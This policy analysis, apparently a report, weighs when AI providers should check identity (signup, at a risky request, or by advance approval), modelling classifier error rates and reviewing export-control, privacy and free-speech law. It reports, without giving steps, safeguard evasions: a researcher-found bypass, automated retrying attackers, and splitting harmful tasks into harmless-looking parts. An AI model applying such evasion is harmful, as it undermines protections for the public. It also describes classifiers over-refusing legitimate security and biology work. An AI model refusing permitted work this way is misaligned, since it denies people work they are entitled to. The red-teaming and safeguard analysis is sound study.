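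A chatbot user who refuses also has different alternatives. A VPN helps when a rule depends on the user's apparent location, as the state laws do, but not when a check applies everywhere or is triggered by conduct on the account. The user could switch to a provider that doesn't ask, or to another company's product built on the same model. They could also download an **open-weight model**, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it. Nobody can demand identification from people who run a model on their own computer, or ban them.

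A small open-weight model may be good enough for a sports fan who wants a team's strategy explained. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and renting it usually means giving a company a payment card. They also tend to lag behind the best closed models, so people with the hardest problems lose the most. A proxy reseller's operator can read every request, so using one would make little sense for someone who refused the check to protect their privacy.

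Displacement also weakens safety. A provider can monitor a suspicious but unverified customer, refuse particular requests and report threats to the police. Once that person moves to a downloaded model, the provider can do none of this. A signup check can therefore reduce misuse on one company's service, and would appear successful in that company's figures, while leaving total misuse unchanged.

### What changes when the check comes later

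Under a signup check, someone without a usable document loses the whole service, including help with a tax form or a medical letter. Under a request-time check or advance approval, they lose only the restricted capability. If a million US adult citizens want to use a chatbot, a signup check shuts out the roughly 11,000 who have no photo identification. If one user in 100 ever asks for something restricted, and people without documents ask as often as anyone else, only about 110 people lose a capability under a later check. A later check also cuts the number of people whom Marmot would wrongly reject on the first attempt from about 104,000 to about 1,040.

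If a service checks identity only for restricted features, people who decline can keep using the rest, so fewer of them have a reason to leave. They lose much more if the provider puts its best models behind the check, as OpenAI has done for developers.

The smaller loss falls on a less random group. Some people who ask for exploit code or details of viral proteins are attackers, but many others need the answer for their work. Employees of a large security firm can pass a demanding check because their employer has registrations, contracts and a compliance office. An independent researcher who looks for flaws at home and reports them may have none of these, and a passport doesn't make up for the lack of an employer. OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access are almost entirely closed to individuals.

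Scientists face the same difficulty. OpenAI's biology programs expect an institution to apply and take responsibility for its staff, and Feldman and colleagues would also make an institution vouch for each researcher. A virologist who has just retired or is between university posts still has the expertise but has no institution to do this. A scientist at a small university abroad does have one, but a reviewer in San Francisco may not have heard of it. Reviews that rely on judgement also risk racial disparities like those researchers found in subjective denials of gun permits.

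Providers have reason to be cautious about people who work alone, because no employer watches them or answers for them. But affiliation is only a rough sign of trustworthiness, and individuals can supply some of the better evidence. An independent researcher can earn the same credit for finding vulnerabilities that Anthropic accepts from testing companies. A provider could accept that credit from individuals too, and make up for the lack of an employer with closer monitoring or a lower usage limit.

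### The case for asking last, or never

A critic of all three timings would judge an account by what it does rather than by who owns it. On this view, checking a passport doesn't make it safe to give a stranger a dangerous answer, because a passport doesn't show what the person intends, and the provider has no reason to ask who wants a harmless one. Determined attackers can also hire someone to pass the check, so the people whose identities are recorded are disproportionately honest.

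Honest people who have to verify their identity may ask fewer questions. A woman in a state that bans abortion might want to know how a particular drug works, and an employee might want to know whether the boss's instructions are legal. Neither question endangers anyone else, but either could hurt the person asking if someone linked it to their name. A signup check can discourage questions on any subject. A check at a risky request doesn't affect most subjects, but it attaches a name at the most sensitive moment, when a curious student has the least reason to think the answer is worth showing a passport.

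Evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. South Korea's Constitutional Court accepted that the real-name rule discouraged expression, and the bank survey shows that some people will give up a useful service for privacy. Neither the ruling nor the survey measures how many questions people would stop asking a chatbot. For paying customers, the additional loss of anonymity is also limited, because they have usually already given a card, an email address and a network address. A verified name mainly makes finding them easier and more reliable.

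That matters for surveillance because an official can ask a provider for the names of everyone who discussed a subject and get a usable list. Enforcement can also spread beyond the original check. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that when people avoid age checks with VPNs or Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, lawmakers may be tempted to block those tools, even though employers routinely use VPNs. It also describes a proposed California law that would extend age rules to all operating systems, including open-source ones such as Linux. If compulsory identification pushed people towards open-weight models, a government could restrict those models for the same reason, although many of their users have never tried to avoid a check.

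Theft is a more immediate danger. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached an outside customer-service company and might have taken photographs of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages. Appealing let users correct a mistake, but it also exposed their documents to the breach. People who are more likely to fail an automated check are also more likely to need an appeal, so they can suffer both a false rejection and a breach.

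The timing of an identity check affects what data a thief could steal. A check at signup collects the most identity documents. A check at a risky request collects fewer but may link them to sensitive requests. Advance approval collects the fewest, but it also collects contracts and client references, which are valuable in themselves. Any provider can reduce the risk by deleting the document images quickly, as Persona does for ChatGPT's age check. But to help investigators later, the provider has to keep at least the person's name, which someone could still steal.

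These are strong reasons to ask for proof of identity rarely, but weaker reasons never to ask, because a provider that knows nothing about its users has to give an honest tester and a criminal the same answer. If the provider asks only when it would otherwise refuse the request, as Wybitul suggests, a person who declines to identify themselves is no worse off than if it never asked.

### Proving one fact without a name

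An **anonymous credential** is a digital document that lets its holder prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. An issuer, such as a government office or professional body, checks the person once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When an AI service needs to check that a user is over 18, the phone computes a *zero-knowledge proof*. This shows that the phone holds a validly signed credential with an early enough birth date, without disclosing the date, the name or the signature. In a good design, the issuer doesn't learn where the person used the credential, even if it compares records with the service.

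*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) treats verifiable digital credentials as one of three main ways to check age, alongside uploading a document and estimating age from a face. Some digital credentials show the same signature each time, so two services can recognise the same person even if neither sees a name.

An anonymous credential can also make a ban stick. The issuer builds a secret number *x* into each person's credential. A service with the name *s* then asks for a pseudonym calculated as

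*P*ₛ = *g*ₛ^*x*

where *g*ₛ is a number that anyone can derive from the service's name. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which recovering *x* from *P*ₛ is impractical for ordinary computers. The phone proves that it used the *x* in its credential. The same person therefore always has the same pseudonym at one service, so they can't return as a stranger after a ban, but they have a different pseudonym at every other service, and the services can't match them. Redwood Research wanted passports partly to make second accounts hard to get, and this would do that without giving the provider a name, provided the issuer gives each person only one credential.

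It would also reduce the harm from a breach, because the AI provider would hold no passport images or names from the check. A professional body could issue a similar credential for a biosafety certificate, so that a virologist could ask about surface proteins without telling the provider who they are.

The main limitation of anonymous verification is that it can't help an investigator find an attacker. If a verified but anonymous user builds a weapon, the provider has only a pseudonym. Some designs let a designated authority uncover the name, perhaps after a court order, but then users have to trust that authority, and surveillance becomes possible again. A provider has to decide whether it wants the check mainly to confirm eligibility and enforce bans, which don't require a name, or to identify attackers, which does.

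Like a passport, the credential also does not reveal what its holder intends to do. People can lend it, as they can lend an account, and an anonymous lender has less to fear from the police. The service can still ban the lender's pseudonym, so that the same credential cannot be used there again.

Anonymous credentials do little for people without documents, because the issuer has to establish who they are before it signs anything. Digital identities are also much less common than paper documents. The World Bank reports that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital identity system for online transactions in 2024. In the surveyed countries that had such a system, only about 32% of adults said they owned a digital identity and 23% had used it. A provider that accepted only anonymous credentials would therefore shut out far more people than one that also accepted passports.

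Users may reveal who they are anyway. A tester who pastes in a client's server names narrows the possibilities to a few people, and the attacker who targeted the South Korean banks typed personal details into a Claude Code session. If only a dozen people hold a particular biosafety credential, proving that you hold it nearly identifies you. Users stay much more anonymous when they prove a fact that millions of people share, such as being over 18.

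## Whether a service can recognise a risky request, with the two timings compared in numbers

A request-time check can't stop anyone whose risky request goes unnoticed. Its value therefore depends on both the classifier's miss rate (the share of risky requests it fails to flag) and its rate of false flags. Providers publish much better evidence about false flags than about misses.

### What the classifier has to notice

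The classifier only has to detect that the security tester is asking for an exploit, not whether the tester is honest. The provider can then ask for a passport.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four categories, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign work such as debugging. Penetration testing and exploit development fall in between, under "high-risk dual use". An identity check makes most sense for these requests because, according to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ only in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Anthropic planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusted.

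Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifier only lets a request through if it looks very clearly safe, so it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many false flags are therefore deliberate. This makes published error rates hard to compare, because a provider can leave deliberate blocks out of its count of mistakes even though they still interrupt developers.

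### How often classifiers flag harmless requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025, Wybitul put the share of queries they wrongly refused at around 0.5%, but that figure is now out of date. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give 0.38% for the old system and 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, for its successor. They measured the new rate by running the successor in the background on real traffic. That rate includes any correct flags, so the false-flag rate can't be higher than 0.05% of that traffic.

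The new system works in two stages. A *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange using almost no extra computation. It flags about 5.5% of them, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. A larger classifier then checks each flagged answer together with the question, and the system combines the two scores. If only 0.05% of exchanges remain flagged at the end, the second stage clears about 99% of those the probe flagged. The probe's many false alarms are acceptable because each one uses only some computing time.

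*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's models, in which only exchanges that score between two thresholds go to a more expensive model. A provider could add an identity check as one more stage, for requests that still look ambiguous after that model has classified them.

Safeguards that cover more ordinary subjects interrupt people far more often. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests went to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false-flag rate. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that a session can be one question or an agent's eight-hour job, and that an interruption matters more during the agent's job.

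The average also doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions fell. A novelist might never have seen one, but Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut the model's measured accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August and reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

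### Legitimate work that the filters stopped

Security researchers complained within days of the June launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said the model refused even to read a blog post, according to the Ukrainian news report *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said the system moved anyone who asked for secure code to the weaker model, and he suspected the filter was reacting to keywords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine incident response and basic forensic work.

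These are anecdotes from people whose work is unusually likely to trigger a filter, so they don't show how common the problem was. But Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign uses that its classifiers are not intended to block, so by its own standard these blocks were either mistakes or a result of the safety margin.

Anthropic then made the filter stricter, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Their report led to the export-control order in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own tests had found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the change probably gave users little extra protection.

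Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September, Fable 5.1 was blocking significantly fewer purely defensive security coding tasks than Fable 5, though still more than the company's less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The interruptions may already have lost Anthropic some business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users were looking to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

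In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the broad filter, arguing that without it users would have had the older model all the time, rather than Fable 5 with fewer interruptions. This is a good defence of refusing too much at launch, but a weaker one of refusing people who would gladly show a passport, because a provider can offer them an identity check instead.

### How often classifiers miss harmful ones

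Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's cybersecurity test set. That is reassuring about familiar kinds of misuse, but real attackers change their wording when a filter stops them, so Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times, see when it was blocked, and go back to try another approach. It succeeded 4.5% of the time, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 queries, neither of which was among the 100 clearly harmful ones.

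Harmful tasks can also be split into harmless-looking parts, so a filter can judge each request reasonably and still miss the project.

Other models are much less consistent. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven of the models refused only 9% to 73% of the time. The scoring method missed some refusals, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

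*BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless equivalents. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless items. Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. If each refusal by Opus had triggered an identity check, the check would have missed 29% of the toxin stand-ins and interrupted work on 18% of the harmless items. A purpose-built classifier should do better, since the models were refusing a task rather than classifying each item.

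None of these figures is the share of dangerous requests that a service misses in ordinary use, because a provider can review the requests it flagged but can't count the dangerous ones it never noticed.

### From requests to users

Wybitul estimated how many queries a very crude filter would affect, using a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, already grouped by topic. He added up the shares of topics containing word fragments such as "virus", "microb", "immune" and "infect", leaving out those that also contained fragments such as "nutri" and "agric". The total was 0.85%. A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

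Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper limit on friction in pathogen biology, because a real system would ask for verification on only some of these subjects. His keywords also covered neuroscience, which probably makes the estimate too high for pathogens. But it could also be too low, because a keyword search misses conversations filed under an unexpected topic, and the data exclude the API, where professional biologists may do much of their work.

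The figure is also a share of conversations, but a provider deciding when to check identity needs to know how many people it will ask. If each conversation had an independent 0.85% chance of triggering a check, someone with 100 conversations would have a 57% chance of being asked at least once. In practice, a virologist would trigger the check repeatedly and most people never would, so the share of users asked would be much smaller. But a low rate per request doesn't guarantee a low rate per user. Even if only 0.05% of exchanges were flagged, at random, about 1% of users would be asked within their first 20 exchanges.

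### An illustrative comparison

Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. An identity check stops 70% of the malicious users who face it and loses 10% of the legitimate ones. The classifier flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of legitimate ones. These numbers are illustrative. The 10% is close to the error rate of the best product in the US government's test of remote identity checks, but nobody has published an evasion rate for AI providers to check the 70% against.

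Let *M* = 1,000 be the number of malicious users and *L* = 9,999,000 the number of legitimate ones. The check stops a share *s* of malicious users and loses a share *r* of legitimate users. The classifier catches a share *c* of malicious users and flags a share *f* of legitimate users.

With a signup check, everyone faces the identity check:

- Malicious users who get through: *M*(1 − *s*) = 1,000 × 0.3 = 300
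- Legitimate users lost: *Lr* = 9,999,000 × 0.1 = 999,900

With a request-time check, only flagged users face it:

- Malicious users who get through: *M*(1 − *c*) + *Mc*(1 − *s*) = 100 + 270 = 370
- Legitimate users denied one capability: *Lfr* = 9,999,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 9,999

Of the 370 malicious users who get through, the classifier misses 100 and the other 270 pass the identity check. If the classifier catches only 50% of malicious users, it misses 500 and another 150 pass the check, so 650 get through.

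In the original case, signup stops 70 more malicious users than the request-time check and loses 989,901 more legitimate ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the break-even point:

*Lr*(1 − *f*) ÷ *Ms*(1 − *c*) = 989,901 ÷ 70 ≈ 14,000

Checking identity at signup is the better choice only if stopping one more malicious user is worth losing about 14,000 legitimate ones. If losing the service costs each legitimate user $100, the average malicious user whom only signup would stop has to be capable of about $1.4 million of harm. A spammer almost certainly couldn't do that much, but someone able to start an epidemic could do many times more, so the better choice depends heavily on how many of those 70 people are planning something that serious.

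Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Malicious users through, signup | Malicious users through, request-time | Legitimate users lost per extra malicious user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 370 | 14,141 |
| Classifier catches 50% | 300 | 650 | 2,828 |
| Classifier catches 99% | 300 | 307 | 141,414 |
| Classifier flags 10% of legitimate users | 300 | 370 | 12,856 |
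| Identity check loses 1% of legitimate users | 300 | 370 | 1,414 |
| Identity check stops 30% of malicious users | 700 | 730 | 32,997 |

The false-flag rate hardly affects the choice between the two timings. Even if the classifier flagged ten times as many legitimate users, a provider would still lose ten times as many people by checking at signup as by checking at the request. The miss rate matters far more, so a provider that relies on request-time checks should accept many false flags to avoid misses, as long as a flag leads to a quick check instead of a refusal. It would still interrupt a million people, most of whom would pass.

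The calculation assumes that the classifier and the identity check fail independently, but a skilled attacker is probably better than average at getting past both. If all 100 users whom the classifier misses could also have passed the identity check, 300 malicious users get through the request-time check, the same number as at signup. If the identity check would have stopped all of them, 400 get through.

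### What the numbers leave out

Some malicious users may never try a service that asks everyone for a passport. Deterring them would raise the share of malicious users that a signup check stops, though some would go elsewhere.

The model also leaves out the value of tracing somebody after harm. With a request-time check, the provider has no verified name for the 100 malicious users the classifier missed. A check at signup would have stopped 70 of them and put a name on file for the other 30, although the name might be false or borrowed. If the classifier caught only half of malicious users, signup would put a name on file for 150 of those it missed, so tracing adds most to the case for signup where detection is poor.

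A provider that checks everyone at signup would normally go on monitoring conduct. If it used the same classifier and refused every flagged request, only 30 of the 300 malicious users who passed signup would get through. But another 89,991 legitimate users would lose a capability, even though they had already shown their documents.

In the break-even calculation, losing one capability counts as much as losing the whole service, though for most people it is a smaller loss. Correcting for this barely changes the result, because the request-time check affects so few legitimate users. Even if losing one capability did them no harm, the break-even would rise only from 14,141 to 14,284.

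### Advance approval in the same model

Under advance approval, the provider refuses flagged requests from everyone it hasn't approved. Let *a* be the share of legitimate users with flagged requests who have already applied and been accepted, and *b* the share of malicious users who win approval. The results are:

- Malicious users who get through: *M*(1 − *c*) + *Mcb*
- Legitimate users denied one capability: *Lf*(1 − *a*)

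If *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%, again only for illustration, the comparison looks like this:

| Policy | Malicious users through | Legitimate users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Signup check | 300 | 999,900 lose the service |
| Request-time check | 370 | 9,999 lose one capability |
| Advance approval | 190 | 39,996 lose one capability |
| Refuse all flagged requests | 100 | 99,990 lose one capability |

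The last row shows the risk of replacing a refusal with a check. If the check stops only 70% of malicious users, 89,991 legitimate users get answers they would have been refused, but so do 270 malicious users. Advance approval lets in only 90 of those 270 because a more demanding application is harder to fake. However, it turns away about 30,000 more legitimate users than the request-time check does.

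Many of those 30,000 people would never have thought to apply for approval. A professional tester knows that exploit code is restricted, but someone reading a blog post that sets off the filter has no reason to seek approval first.

Advance approval also fails to stop the 100 malicious users whom the classifier misses, as long as the public model can give them what they want. If the provider kept the capability in a separate model and the public model lacked it, only the malicious users who won approval could get it. With *b* at 10%, that would again be 100 people, but the number would depend entirely on how well the provider judged applications.

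## What the law requires, allows and forbids at each moment

A provider can't choose when to verify identity on these numbers alone, because the law sometimes sets the timing. China's broad rules require online services to know their users' real identities. The United States and the European Union have no such general rule for AI services, but they have narrower laws on exports, children, personal data, speech and discrimination, which favour different timings.

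### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone.

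The government was reacting to the method Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities.

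On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later, it dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

#### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

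A network address wouldn't have shown whether a user was barred, because it gives only a rough location and the order also covered some foreigners living in the United States. A passport wouldn't always have been enough either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of "foreign national" left out lawful US residents. An Indian security tester with a US residence permit could therefore keep using Fable 5, while a colleague with an Indian passport and no permit could not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed to see their immigration papers.

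Business customers were harder still, because one API key can serve thousands of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to Claude. Only the employer would know who the employee was.

If a signup check had recorded citizenship or permanent residence, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running that evening for individual subscribers in the United States who had proved their status. Foreign users would still have lost access. A check that accepted driving licences would not have helped, and no signup check would have identified the employees using an API key.

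Anthropic could have got much of the same benefit by checking people when they tried to use Fable 5. It could have closed the model on Friday and readmitted people over the following days as they proved their status, without checking anyone who was content with an older model. Building that check and reviewing immigration papers would have taken time, but far fewer people would have had to hand over documents.

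Users with advance approval regained access first. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations, so the government could clear some of them before Fable 5 returned. But their vetting hadn't protected them from the original order, because an approved company can still employ foreign nationals.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to cover citizenship and nationality, "presumably" to comply with the order. PPC Land's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* dates the policy's provisions on identity documents and face scans to 8 June, four days before the letter arrived, so they weren't a response to the order.

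#### What lawyers advised

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. It also advised them to identify which employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the model, and to record when access stopped and what replaced the model. The firm told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. HSF Kramer advised companies to review their vendor contracts and prepare for suddenly losing a model they depend on.

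Following this advice doesn't require collecting everyone's passport at signup. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for more selective checks, though it concerns AI companies' own staff. It recommends technology control plans, which defence contractors and chipmakers have long used to decide who may see controlled technology. For most employees, a company would check only their status and whether they appear on government lists. People who test a model's ability to help with weapons would face a closer review, and those who could copy the model itself would face the closest.

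#### Whether using a model is an export

The government used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country (a **deemed export**).

The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether answering a prompt releases any technology, because the user never sees the source code or the model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Rozenshtein considers the order's authority plausible, partly because some answers might be information needed to use controlled items. But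 that would justify restricting particular answers more easily than banning all foreign access. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the government's best case, that it is prudent to stop a possible export first and settle the technical facts later.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the order but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because the case ended without a ruling, the government could send a similar letter about another model, and a provider would again have to decide within hours whom it could keep serving.

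### Rules that favour a check at signup

#### China

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities when they provide internet access, phone service, instant messaging or a place to publish information. Operators must refuse service to anyone who won't comply. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, images and speech, have placed a similar duty on providers of those services. Providers must verify users by phone number, identity number, business registration or the national online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish.

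The draft of China's rules on generative AI explicitly required providers to verify users' real identities, but the final version, in force since August 2023, left that requirement out. The older laws still apply, so the duty to verify identity is clearest for services that let users publish or send messages, and less clear for private chatbot conversations.

In practice, many Chinese services confirm a user's mobile number. Buying a SIM card in China requires identification, so the AI service relies on the phone company's identity check. This is quick and easy for the user, but when a proxy reseller registers the account, the number identifies only the reseller, not the reseller's customers.

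Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to use a voluntary, state-issued online identity that confirms who they are without giving the website their name or number. Unlike a well-designed anonymous credential, however, it depends on a government system that knows who each user is.

Chinese law also limits how a service may verify identity. Under rules in force since June 2025, an organisation can't make face recognition the only method if another method would work. A Chinese provider may therefore have to identify its users while also offering them an alternative to face recognition.

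#### Children's age

The **GUARD Act**, a US Senate bill, is the closest American counterpart to China's approach. As introduced in October 2025, it would require every chatbot user to have an account and pass a reasonable age check. Typing in a birth date wouldn't count. Existing users would have to pass the check too, and providers would have to freeze their accounts until they did. The bill has cleared committee but isn't law.

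California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, uses a much less demanding method. Whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age or birth date, and the operating system will send one of four age groups to apps that request it: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law as enacted requires no identity document. A parent can enter the age once for every app on a child's tablet, and a chatbot company receives the age group but not the user's name.

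AB 1043 relies on people telling the truth about age. A teenager who sets up their own laptop can claim to be 30. The law is also written around apps, so a chatbot opened in a web browser may get no age signal. The law could make age checks at signup unnecessary for many families, but it doesn't help a provider trace an attacker or establish nationality.

#### Cloud customers

The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have required each provider to keep a written program suited to its own risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. It would also have let Commerce exempt providers with good systems for detecting and deterring abuse, so monitoring could have replaced identity checks at signup. AGORA lists it only as a proposal, so companies have no duty to follow it.

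In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding chip export controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

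The rule took effect on 19 November. Its threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre near that size has to find out who owns its corporate customers, probably before it signs a contract. A chatbot subscriber uses far less computing power than that. The rule also removed model weights from the government's list of controlled items, so it doesn't support checking the nationality of ordinary Claude users.

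Congress could widen the government's powers through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill could affect how BIS treats AI models, though it doesn't require anyone to show identification. Freshfields adds that the bill covers negligence as well as deliberate conduct. Covering negligence would give companies a reason to ask who their customers are before BIS told them to.

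### Rules that favour asking later or asking for less

#### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't specify when a company should check identity. It requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data and to collect only the data necessary for that purpose, a principle called **data minimisation**. A company also doesn't have to identify people just to comply with the regulation.

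This makes a universal signup check hard, though not impossible, to justify. A provider that asks for a passport when someone requests exploit code can cite the request as its reason. It has a weaker case for asking someone who wants a recipe, and a still weaker one for collecting every European user's nationality in case the US government issues another order. The provider would have a much better justification if EU or national law required the check.

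The GDPR sets stricter conditions for selfies. A photograph becomes biometric data when software measures the face to confirm who someone is, and the company then needs one of a short list of special justifications. For a private AI service, the most likely one is explicit consent, which people must be able to refuse without suffering for it. The technology lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted in PPC Land, notes that Anthropic's policy describes verification as a choice but doesn't state what happens to a user who declines.

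Timing affects whether that choice is real. If a provider offers no alternative to a face scan, a user who refuses loses the whole service at signup but perhaps only one answer at a risky request. The safest approach at either point is to offer another route, such as a digital credential or a person who compares the photographs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the biometric rule for checks in which the data stay under the user's control. That change could make face matching on the user's own phone easier to justify, but it wouldn't help a provider that stores the scans.

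#### Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is stricter in one respect, because people can sue under it without proving harm. Before a company scans someone's face, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release, which can be signed electronically. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

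The Illinois law doesn't forbid scanning every user at signup, but doing so increases the damages a provider risks if its consent form is defective. A provider with 100,000 users in Illinois would risk $100 million for negligence alone, compared with $1 million if it scanned only the 1% who make a risky request. Banks subject to federal financial privacy law are exempt, so an AI company that copied a bank's identity check would take on a risk that the bank doesn't have.

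Under a 2024 amendment to Illinois's biometric privacy law, a person whom a company scans repeatedly by the same method can recover damages only once. This reduces the legal risk of asking for a new selfie before each risky request. But to compare that selfie with the original, the company must keep a record of the user's face. The law requires the company to destroy that record once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the user's last contact, whichever comes first.

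#### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic from asking users for a passport at any point, though other laws might. A statute that forced Anthropic to ask could violate users' First Amendment rights.

The leading recent case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a challenge to a Texas law requiring age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Texas's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age. Because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech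 than necessary. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, under which the government must also show that no less restrictive method would work.

Supporters of the GUARD Act can argue that, like the Texas law in *Paxton*, it asks adults only for proof of age. But that law concerned material that children have no constitutional right to see, and most of what people ask chatbots about is not in that category. Teenagers have a right to read about the French Revolution, for example, and so do adults who would rather not show identification first. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked a state law that required app stores to check everyone's age, comparing it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door. The ruling was early and open to appeal, but it shows that a judge can accept *Paxton* and still reject an age check that covers all kinds of speech.

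*Paxton* gives even less support to a law meant to trace attackers. The Texas statute forbids companies that check ages from keeping identifying information, whereas a tracing law would have to require companies to keep names. The United States also has no general ban on sharing dangerous knowledge to which lawmakers could add an identity check. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to build a bomb if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student does, but it doesn't prohibit publishing the chemistry.

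A law requiring an identity check at a risky request could also be challenged. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court thought people would be afraid to put their names to such a request. A law requiring people to show identification before reading about viruses could deter them in the same way, although the government would have a stronger safety argument than it had for holding the mail.

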